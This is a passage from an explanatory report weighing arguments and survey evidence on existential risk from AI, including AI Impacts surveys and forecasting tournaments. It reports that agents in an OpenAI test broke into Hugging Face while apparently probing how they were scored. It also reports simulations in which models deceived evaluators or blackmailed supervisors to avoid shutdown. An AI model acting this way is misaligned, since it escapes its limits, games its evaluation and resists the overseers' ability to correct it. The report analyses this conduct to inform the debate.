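Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote the most developed recent case against the threat. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, but over decades. They distinguish between new AI methods, the applications people build with them, and adoption, the especially slow stage in which organizations change how they work. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that he expects large effects, good or bad, to take decades because there are so many bottlenecks between better models and those effects.

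If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have time to notice failures and correct them. They also think control depends on much more than a system's goals. Companies can restrict what an AI has access to, monitor it and build in circuit breakers, as engineers do with other dangerous machinery. A business would be unlikely to put an AI in charge of a factory after seeing it misread instructions on small tasks. They answer Russell's question by denying that intelligence automatically brings power, since people decide how much power to give a machine. They regard the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent.

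The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes nearly all of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that advanced AI will spread quickly, that there are no strict speed limits on its progress, and that control without alignment will not be enough. The strongest reason to doubt the comforting part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is that a disaster could happen before a system is adopted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test at OpenAI, so no customer had tried them on small tasks and no business had given them any power. Texas Public Radio reports that swarms of agents hacked OpenAI too. Slow adoption gives people far less protection from a system that can break out of its developer's computers than from one that must be widely used before it can do much harm.

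To their credit, Narayanan and Kapoor made predictions that could prove them wrong. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues that such predictions have already failed or soon will. The persuasion prediction is harder to test than it looks, because an AI that wins a debate or raises money for charity has not clearly persuaded anyone to act against their own interests.

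*A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* argues that recent warnings may be sincere but mistaken, and that AI mainly amplifies dangers that already exist. It proposes strengthening society against pandemics and cyberattacks whether or not superintelligence is coming. A 2019 report estimated that adequate pandemic preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year, but governments did not pay it. People on either side of the debate could support such measures, which would help against an AI that spread a virus but would not restore control over that AI.

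### Do forecasters know anything about this risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to attaching a probability to the threat. They first published this argument in July 2024, and republished it with a new preface in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, because they thought such numbers were influencing politicians more than ever. They do not object to forecasting in general, but they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none works for extinction by AI.

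One way to estimate the risk is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. But no past case resembles a superintelligence, and comparisons with animal extinctions or the industrial revolution give no information about whether people could control one. Another way is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because asteroids obey known physical laws, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and an estimate based on it is only as reliable as the person's record on similar questions.

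Forecasters' track records are little help, because it takes so long to find out whether someone is good at judging rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unlikely events, and none of them happens. That would occur about 37% of the time even if 1% were right, so it is very weak evidence that her estimates were too high. She would need roughly 300 such questions, with none of the events happening, before 1% looked clearly too high. Nobody has a record of that kind on questions that resemble human extinction.

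The philosopher Carissa Véliz agrees that these numbers are guesses. In a book quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), she writes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticises journalists for assuming that the people who make AI must know best. Being able to build a model doesn't guarantee that someone can predict what society will do with it.

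This criticism is valid against anyone who presents 10% as a measurement, but it does not show that the risk is small, and neither does Huang's attack on Hinton's estimate. A government that leaves AI alone is also acting on a guess. As Carlsmith put it, our actions often express bets about the future even if we never make a forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They mention limits on open-weight models, which would impose definite burdens for a speculative benefit. This is a serious argument, but fairness also gives a reason for restrictions. The Irish Times reports Véliz's comment that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. A company that builds superintelligence exposes everyone to danger because of its own controversial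 belief that it can stay in control.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

For a long time the case for the threat had theory behind it and very few observations. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in the goals people set them, as the racing boat did, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power. As late as December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argued that sixty years after I. J. Good's speculation, researchers had still not observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment that nobody could fix. (The absence of the last is no comfort, since anyone who was going to observe it would be in no position to publish.)

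The Hugging Face attack gave scientists something closer to an example. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigated it and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test was scored. Nobody had told them to break into another company, and they apparently did so as a means to an end, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. LeCun wrote in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous and that nobody had a good design for one that could find new strategies in the real world. He was probably right then, but the attack undermines that claim now.

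Controlled experiments provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, mentions reports that models in simulations tried to deceive their evaluators or blackmail fictional supervisors who were about to shut them down. Researchers usually designed these scenarios to leave a model few other ways of reaching its goal, so the results show that the behaviour can occur, but not how often it would in ordinary use. Russell overstated the evidence when he told NDTV that scientists know AI systems have "a very strong self-preservation instinct", because a model that resists shutdown might instead be pursuing some other goal or imitating the many stories about robots in its training data.

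Events in 2026 have done less to weaken other objections. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the probability estimates because there is a lack of comparable past cases, and one contained attack does not supply them. LeCun's expectation that people would notice and correct failures also fits what happened, since OpenAI detected the attack, disclosed it and paused some of its training. There is also still little independent evidence that AI can improve itself without people. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an August 2026 study that found AI agents unable to do open-ended AI research. In its two case studies, the agents did all the engineering for unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had posed the questions rejected the results.

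### How six moderate disagreements multiply

In 2021 Carlsmith gave each of his six claims a probability and multiplied them together. The table compares his figures with those of two imaginary people, one fairly confident of every claim and the other fairly doubtful.

| Claim | Carlsmith, 2021 | Worried person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 30% |
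| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| Some seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 80% | 30% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 30% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 26%** | **about 0.07%** |

At each step the worried person's figure is less than three times the sceptic's, but after six steps her result is about 360 times his. Yet each thinks the other could be right about any single claim. Smaller differences also grow. Someone who gives each step 70% ends up with about 12%, compared with less than 5% for someone who gives each step 60%. A person could even reach LeCun's figure of about 0.01% by giving every step a chance of about 22%, which expresses doubt but is hardly dismissive.

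Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier claims are true, and people find it difficult to estimate them that way. Someone might put the chance of enormous damage at 30% in general. If she knew that safe systems had turned out much harder to build, and that companies were tempted to use the unsafe ones anyway, her estimate should be much higher. If she forgets to adjust it, her final answer will be too low.

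Steps can also be correlated because one view of the world underlies all of them. An undecided person might think that either the worried person or the sceptic is right about everything, with a 50% chance for each. Her probability of catastrophe is then the average of 26% and 0.07%, or about 13%. If she instead averages their figures at each of the six steps, she gets 55% every time, and the product is 2.8%. The first answer is nearly five times the second because it assumes that a person who is wrong about one step is more likely to be wrong about the next.

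Her 13% is also misleading, because she thinks the risk is either quite high or almost nothing. Bates draws attention to this problem in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. His best estimate of the risk is about 1.6%, but he prefers to show the whole spread of possibilities, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. The average is still useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention, just as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire.

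Carlsmith acknowledged that long chains have another bias. People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so dividing an argument into more steps tends to lower the final estimate. Asking about survival instead of catastrophe therefore raises the estimated risk. If survival requires four separate things to go well and each has an 80% chance, the probability of survival is only 41%. Carlsmith tried versions with fewer steps and versions about things going well, and adjusted his figures so that the results agreed. He also warned that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to happen.

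Finally, a chain covers only one route to disaster. Someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith thought such cases might add a percentage point or two to his 5%. His figure also leaves out Bengio's reckless individual who misuses AI on purpose and Russell's slow surrender of human skills, because neither requires a machine to seek power. His 5% is therefore a lower bound on his own estimate of the total risk from AI. He also thought the figure might be too high, because the scenario seemed to him a very specific way for the future to go and most of the people he discussed it with were already worried.

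By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. His original estimate would rise to about 9.9%, not quite double, if it were certain that people could build such systems and would want to, and his other four figures stayed the same. Progress in AI alone could therefore raise it no further. Any additional increase has to come from his judgments about whether people could keep such systems safe and correct them when they fail. Those judgments also depend on timing. He gave safe design a fairly good chance partly because fifty years is a long time to work on it, and researchers will have had less time if capable systems arrive much earlier.

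## What surveys of AI researchers show

Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, while Yann LeCun has put it below 0.01%. Reporters would quote either man whatever he said, so their fame does not show whose view is closer to that of a typical AI researcher. When AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asked thousands of researchers to estimate the risk, the typical answer was 5% or 10%, far closer to Hinton's figure. But when a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of researchers what worried them most about AI, very few mentioned an existential threat. The same researcher could give both answers, by putting the risk at 5% and worrying more about something else.

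### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts writes to every author it can find from leading AI publications rather than choosing experts by reputation. It drew these authors from two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and has drawn them from five conferences and a journal since 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Grace, explains that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that people's views on extinction would not affect whether they took part. Respondents received $50. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that nearly all the questions stayed the same from 2016 to 2023, so the rounds can be compared.

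| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median risk of extinction or a similar outcome | Year by which human-level AI is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | above 15% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

"Human-level AI" here means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The risk figure for 2016 comes from a question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". The later figures come from a question about the probability that future progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The later wording is close to this report's definition of an existential threat.

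AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 answers were 10% or higher, so the median reported in the press looks right.

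Public figures have been less careful about what the number refers to. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, told TVW that the median view among these researchers was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. AI Impacts says it does not know how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but sees some evidence that the share is low.

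The survey is also older than its publication date suggests, so nobody who answered it knew about the Hugging Face attack or Jacob Coxon's resignation. AI Impacts believes that researchers at the leading companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it uses to find respondents. The results are therefore weak evidence for or against Coxon's claim that the people building frontier models privately expect disaster.

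### The typical researcher and the average one

In 2023 the median answer to the general question was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. A small example shows how the two can differ so much. Suppose seven researchers give these answers:

0%, 1%, 2%, **5%**, 10%, 25%, 70%

The median of the seven answers is the middle one, 5%. The mean is their sum divided by seven, about 16%. Ten of those sixteen percentage points come from the researcher who answered 70%. If she had answered 100%, the mean would be about 20%, but the median would still be 5%.

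The median describes a typical researcher, so it is better than the mean for judging whether Hinton's or LeCun's view is unusual. Someone who trusts all seven equally, like the undecided person in the earlier example, should use the mean to decide how much to spend on prevention.

The example also helps to explain why the median doubled between 2023 and 2024. If the researcher in the middle changes her answer from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, while the mean rises only from 16.1% to 16.9%. People tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when a few of them change their answers. In the actual surveys, the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Some of that rise may reflect who replied, since the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried, but the doubled median doesn't show that they became twice as worried.

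The researchers disagreed widely, which neither figure shows. The middle 90% of the answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. At least one researcher in twenty therefore answered 0%, and about as many answered 70% or more, so some researchers hold views close to LeCun's and others hold views close to those of the most pessimistic of Coxon's former colleagues. Hinton's 10–20% is much nearer the middle, although he was estimating only the chance of extinction, and only within thirty years.

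Asking a chatbot about the risk gives a misleading impression of how widely researchers' views range. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of 241 AI models with those of the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in 2023. The middle 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, and the researchers' answers varied about five times as much. The models were trained on much the same text, which probably includes reports of these surveys, so their agreement does not independently confirm the 10% figure.

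Some researchers think the risk is considerable but still expect AI to turn out well. In a 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. Among the pessimists, 59% put the chance of extremely good outcomes at 5% or more.

### How much the wording matters

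Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that the way the survey asked its questions promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He also objected that some questions required respondents to assume that someone would build human-level AI, which not every researcher accepts.

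That second objection applies to only one of the four questions about catastrophe. In that question, respondents were told to assume human-level AI and divide 100% among five kinds of outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad. Offering five categories may well encourage people to put something in each, which may be why some optimists and pessimists gave a few per cent to the opposite extreme. But the other three questions neither offered categories nor assumed human-level AI, and their median answers were at least as high.

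There is better evidence for Dietterich's general complaint in the answers themselves. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment:

- "future AI advances" cause it, at any time (median 5%);
- "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it (median 10%);
- future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years (median 5%).

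The median probability given for a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI was twice the median for a catastrophe from AI in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe and so cannot be more probable than all of them together. The most likely explanation is a familiar psychological effect in which an event seems more probable when someone describes how it would happen. This would not affect people who already had a fixed probability in mind, so many respondents apparently work out an estimate when they read the question, and the wording influences their answer.

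The researchers are even less consistent about dates. In the 2024 survey, Portfolio reports, they thought machines had an even chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every *occupation*, they answered 2098. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, but they are 56 years apart.

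A 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues found a far larger effect. They gave one group of respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". This group's answers were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way.

AI Impacts gives two replies. First, a researcher who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to write a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Second, if careful thought led people to such tiny figures, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject would give lower answers than others, but their answers are similar or slightly higher. AI Impacts also says it knows of no replication of the result.

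These are good reasons to doubt that the typical researcher really believes the risk is one in a million, but they do not show that she believes it is 5%. The lightning example may have lowered people's answers, just as asking them to fill in a percentage raises them, and they may have no settled estimate at all. The safest conclusion is that most researchers who answer are unwilling to dismiss the risk. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave it at least a 10% chance in 2023, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

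### Who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part in its survey. If researchers who were worried about AI were much more likely to reply than others, the results would overstate the field's concern.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put an adapted version of the 2023 question to the audience of a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, roughly three times the AI researchers' mean. The question differed slightly and two years had passed, but much of the gap probably arose because people who choose to attend an event on AI and extinction are already worried about it.

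AI Impacts has several reasons to think that people's views on AI risk did not affect who took part in its surveys. The invitation was vague and did not mention risk. About 95% of people who answered one question in 2023 finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. In 2022 AI Impacts also tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the response rates were similar.

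AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Only about 10% said a great deal. Those who said little or very little, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, gave a median risk of 5%, the same as everyone else. This is AI Impacts' best evidence that worried enthusiasts did not produce the 5% figure, even if they replied at a higher rate.

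Yet this test, which removes enthusiasts from the sample, cannot detect sceptics who, like Dietterich, stay out of it on purpose. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined explain why, and twelve did. Two objected partly to how others might use the results, such as to campaign for slowing AI down. AI Impacts notes that, going by this tiny poll, such objectors could be about 10% of non-respondents, but it considers that unlikely.

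Suppose 10% of the non-respondents in 2023, or 8.5% of everyone invited, were objectors who would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents would have answered like the respondents. The true median would then be the answer about 45% of the way up the list of actual answers, instead of halfway. AI Impacts has checked that point, and the answer there is still 5%. To change the result, far more sceptics would have to be boycotting the survey, or the people who were too busy to reply would have to be much less worried than those who did. Either is possible with a response rate of 15%, and more easily so with a rate of 10%.

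Some of the known biases would lower the reported risk rather than raise it. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond in 2023, and those who did respond gave a higher median risk.

### Can researchers forecast this at all?

AI Impacts accepts that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that nobody has a record of predicting comparable events, which applies to the survey's 2,778 respondents as much as to a single forecaster. Averaging many guesses removes errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that everyone shares.

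The surveys provide a partial record of how well researchers forecast an easier question, when human-level AI will arrive, and it is not encouraging. In 2016 they thought human-level AI was as likely as not by 2061, 45 years away. By 2024 that date had moved to 2042, 18 years away. It moved closer in every round, though a group that weighed the evidence well would sometimes have moved it back. AI Impacts added four publications to its pool in 2023, which may explain a little of the change. Researchers who repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve might also be wrong about the danger, but this record does not show whether they overestimate or underestimate it.

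Grace defends the surveys on more modest grounds. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worried about extinction, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. The surveys show that it is false, even if the 5% figure is inaccurate, because thousands of researchers gave answers above zero.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggested that experts who know the technology are still divided because many of them do not know the arguments. He surveyed 111 people, mostly academics who had published at one of the conferences AI Impacts uses for its surveys, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

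People who thought future AIs would be "tools without their own goals or drives" were also more likely to think that talk of catastrophe was overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool and contrasts it with the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. People who hold the second view expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and think AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

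These two views correspond closely to the argument between LeCun and Stuart Russell over the coffee robot. But they are clusters of opinions, and the experts do not necessarily form two camps. Field counted two opinions as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, on a scale where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. A correlation of 0.25 is quite weak, so many people must combine opinions from both clusters. For example, 43% of his respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A person can consistently think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want someone to study it.

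Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, which the coffee robot illustrates. He writes in his summary that 21% "had heard of" it, but his detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. That is still a remarkably large share for an idea so central to the case that Russell and others make.

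Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think the risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23) or that people can always switch AI off (−0.30). Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, explaining the ideas to sceptics should change their minds.

His data do not establish this, because low concern could instead cause unfamiliarity. People who worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, and so to learn its vocabulary, than people who think the worry is silly.

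Third, a person's job may explain both their knowledge of the terms and their level of worry. Field deliberately sent his survey to safety researchers who had taken part in the fellowship that funded him, and ten of his respondents worked on AI safety. They know the terms because they use them at work, and they are far more worried than the rest. Suppose these ten rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence at 3.5 on Field's scale from 0 to 4, while everyone else averaged about 1, and that knowledge made no difference to anyone else's opinion. Those ten people alone would then produce a correlation of about −0.2, nearly as strong as the one Field found, because the two groups differed so much on whether the risks are overstated.

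Field also asked about ordinary machine learning, including Markov random fields, a fairly specialized statistical method. The better people knew these, the more they agreed that human-level AI is too far away to worry about, with a correlation of 0.28. A sceptic could therefore use Field's reasoning to argue the opposite, that worry comes from not knowing enough machine learning, but neither inference is safe.

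Field ran one test that could separate cause from effect. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings, then asked for their opinions again. Three were warnings, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and the warnings had no clearly greater effect than the article. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments. But people learn little from a few minutes' reading. Also, only 87 participants answered again, about 22 for each reading, so Field could have detected only a large effect.

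The much larger AI Impacts survey gives a further reason for doubt. If unfamiliarity caused low concern, researchers who had hardly thought about superhuman machines should have given low estimates of the risk. Their median was the same as everyone else's. (Thinking about a subject is not quite the same as knowing its technical terms, but the two surely overlap.)

### Do researchers want to slow down?

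*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. This was almost certainly the survey that the technology news site Cybernews ran online from 1 to 9 October 2026, since the description does not fit any of the surveys by AI Impacts, Field or UCL. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40% of the respondents wanted to slow work on the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily. The two groups add up to about 55%, but "stop" is too strong a word for the temporary suspension that the second group chose.

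Only 103 people answered the Cybernews survey. Even if Cybernews had picked them at random, the margin of error on 55% would be about ten percentage points either way, so the true figure could be below half. The respondents also did not have to meet AI Impacts' standard. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* says that Cybernews accepted anyone who had written or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that had not been peer-reviewed.

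The result is still interesting because it dates from a month after Coxon resigned. When AI Impacts asked researchers in December 2024 which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose slower, 34% faster and 29% the current pace. Support for slowing down may therefore have grown considerably by October 2026, but the two surveys had different respondents and questions. Wording matters too. In a survey that Tech Brew (2025) described, four in ten researchers said that developers should not build AI as quickly as possible, and 29% thought they should. Opposing the greatest possible speed is a much weaker position than wanting development to slow down from its current pace.

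The Cybernews respondents do not seem more pessimistic about the outcome than respondents to earlier surveys. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century, which is within the range that AI Impacts found in 2023. If support for a slowdown really has risen while estimates of the risk have not, researchers may have changed their minds about what companies can be trusted to do, or about how soon the danger will arrive. About 64% of the Cybernews respondents found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years.

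Researchers, like public figures, can agree about the danger and disagree about policy. In the 2024 survey, 51% put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, but only 34% preferred a slower pace of AI development. At least one respondent in six therefore saw a risk that high and still did not favour slowing down. Safety research had much broader support, with 72% wanting more of it.

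### What worries researchers most

The UCL team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the team found "a very different story" from the warnings about extinction. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

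AI Impacts criticizes the survey because only 4% of the people contacted responded, the survey team excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys, and the team did not clearly explain how it chose whom to invite. These criticisms are fair but unlikely to explain the result. Even if the survey had missed three worried researchers for every one it reached, their share would have been only about 11%.

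The difference between the questions explains much more. A researcher might think AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity at some point and be certain that it is already filling the internet with lies. If asked what worries her most, she may well mention the lies, because she sees them every day. AI Impacts would count her among the half of the field who put the risk at 10% or more, and UCL would count her among the 97% who named something else. If every AI researcher were like her, answers to the open question would show no concern about extinction.

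The AI Impacts surveys offer evidence that many researchers do think this way. In 2024, AI Impacts listed things that might happen in the next thirty years and asked respondents how much concern each deserved. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern according to 83% of respondents, compared with 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Even when AI Impacts named the danger for them, fewer researchers were this concerned about it than about more ordinary harms, which is consistent with the UCL answers. Still, nearly half thought it deserved at least substantial concern, which the 3% figure alone would not have shown.

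The Cybernews respondents had similar priorities after the Hugging Face attack. Asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and 28.2% chose economic and political effects. Fewer chose systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

An open question measures which concerns researchers think of first. The answers show that Hinton and Russell do not speak for the field when they make extinction their main subject, and they are better evidence on this point than answers to a closed question. But an open question allows only one or two answers, so it cannot show how many researchers take a lesser concern seriously. A closed question measures how people judge a danger once someone has named it, which makes it the better evidence that the typical researcher disagrees with LeCun's view that the risk is negligible.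 But almost everyone supplies a number, including people who had no opinion until they read the question. A survey that asked the same people the open question first and the closed one afterwards would show how often researchers who never mention extinction still give it a one-in-ten chance.

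## Structured debates and forecasting exercises between people who disagree

Surveys usually record what people think before anyone has argued with them. If sceptics and worried people disagree mainly because they do not know each other's arguments, as Field suspected of many sceptics, they should move closer once they have to explain their views to each other. A public debate in 2023 tested this on an audience, and the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, tested it more carefully in two long exercises.

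### The Munk debate

In June 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate before a paying audience in Toronto on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. Audience support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won because the series awards victory to the side that gains votes.

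A shift of three percentage points can occur without anyone changing their mind. If 100 people vote at the start, 67 of them for the motion, and eight of those 67 do not vote at the end, the motion's share falls to 59 out of 92, or 64%.

The motion was also vague. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could vote either way, depending on whether she considers that a threat, and she could switch sides because a debater persuaded her to use the word differently. Even a large and genuine shift would mainly show which pair argued better that evening to people who had chosen to buy a ticket. The vote also measured the listeners' views, so it doesn't explain why experts such as Bengio and LeCun do not persuade each other.

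### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's first exercise ran from June to October 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Superforecasters are generalists with a strong record of forecasting short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. Only some of the experts specialized in AI, while others studied dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

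The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organizers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team read another team's summary of its arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about extinction, because it takes so long to find out who was right. The organizers therefore paid for accuracy on questions with early answers, and for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. These payments gave participants a financial reason to persuade each other with good arguments.

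*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither experts nor superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts were more pessimistic about every cause of extinction, but the difference was greatest for AI.

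Readers of the results quickly suggested that the discussion had been too shallow. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander pointed out that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and had to fit them in among a dozen other questions. One participant thought that none of the experts he met knew much about machine learning, and another noticed that his team's discussions dwindled over the months. If these criticisms were right, the tournament had not really tested whether understanding the other side changes minds.

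### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The institute responded to these complaints with a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023. Psychologists call this format an adversarial collaboration, because opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study at length. A journal version, Rosenberg and Karger's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

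The eleven sceptics had all taken part in the tournament, put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The organizers expected the eleven members of the "concerned" group to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of the concerned group. Others came from the wider effective altruism movement, which directs money and careers to where it estimates they will do the most good and was an early funder of AI safety work.

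The participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarize the other's view and look for facts that might change their minds. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive for AI and questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

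| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The groups' estimates moved slightly closer together, but little of the change came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4 that March. Those three would probably have lowered their estimates without ever speaking to a sceptic. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics (2%) was still below the lowest in the concerned group (2.4%).

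The study defined an existential catastrophe more narrowly than most public figures do. It counted only extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. A world where AI ruled eight billion people would not count, however little say they had. One concerned participant lowered her estimate because she had come to think AI would more likely take power without destroying humanity.

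Some of the sceptics' confidence came from this definition, since many argued that killing everyone is extremely hard. When the organizers asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median answer rose to 1% among sceptics but was 32% among concerned participants. So the disagreement cannot mainly be about whether a few people in remote places would survive.

### Did they understand each other?

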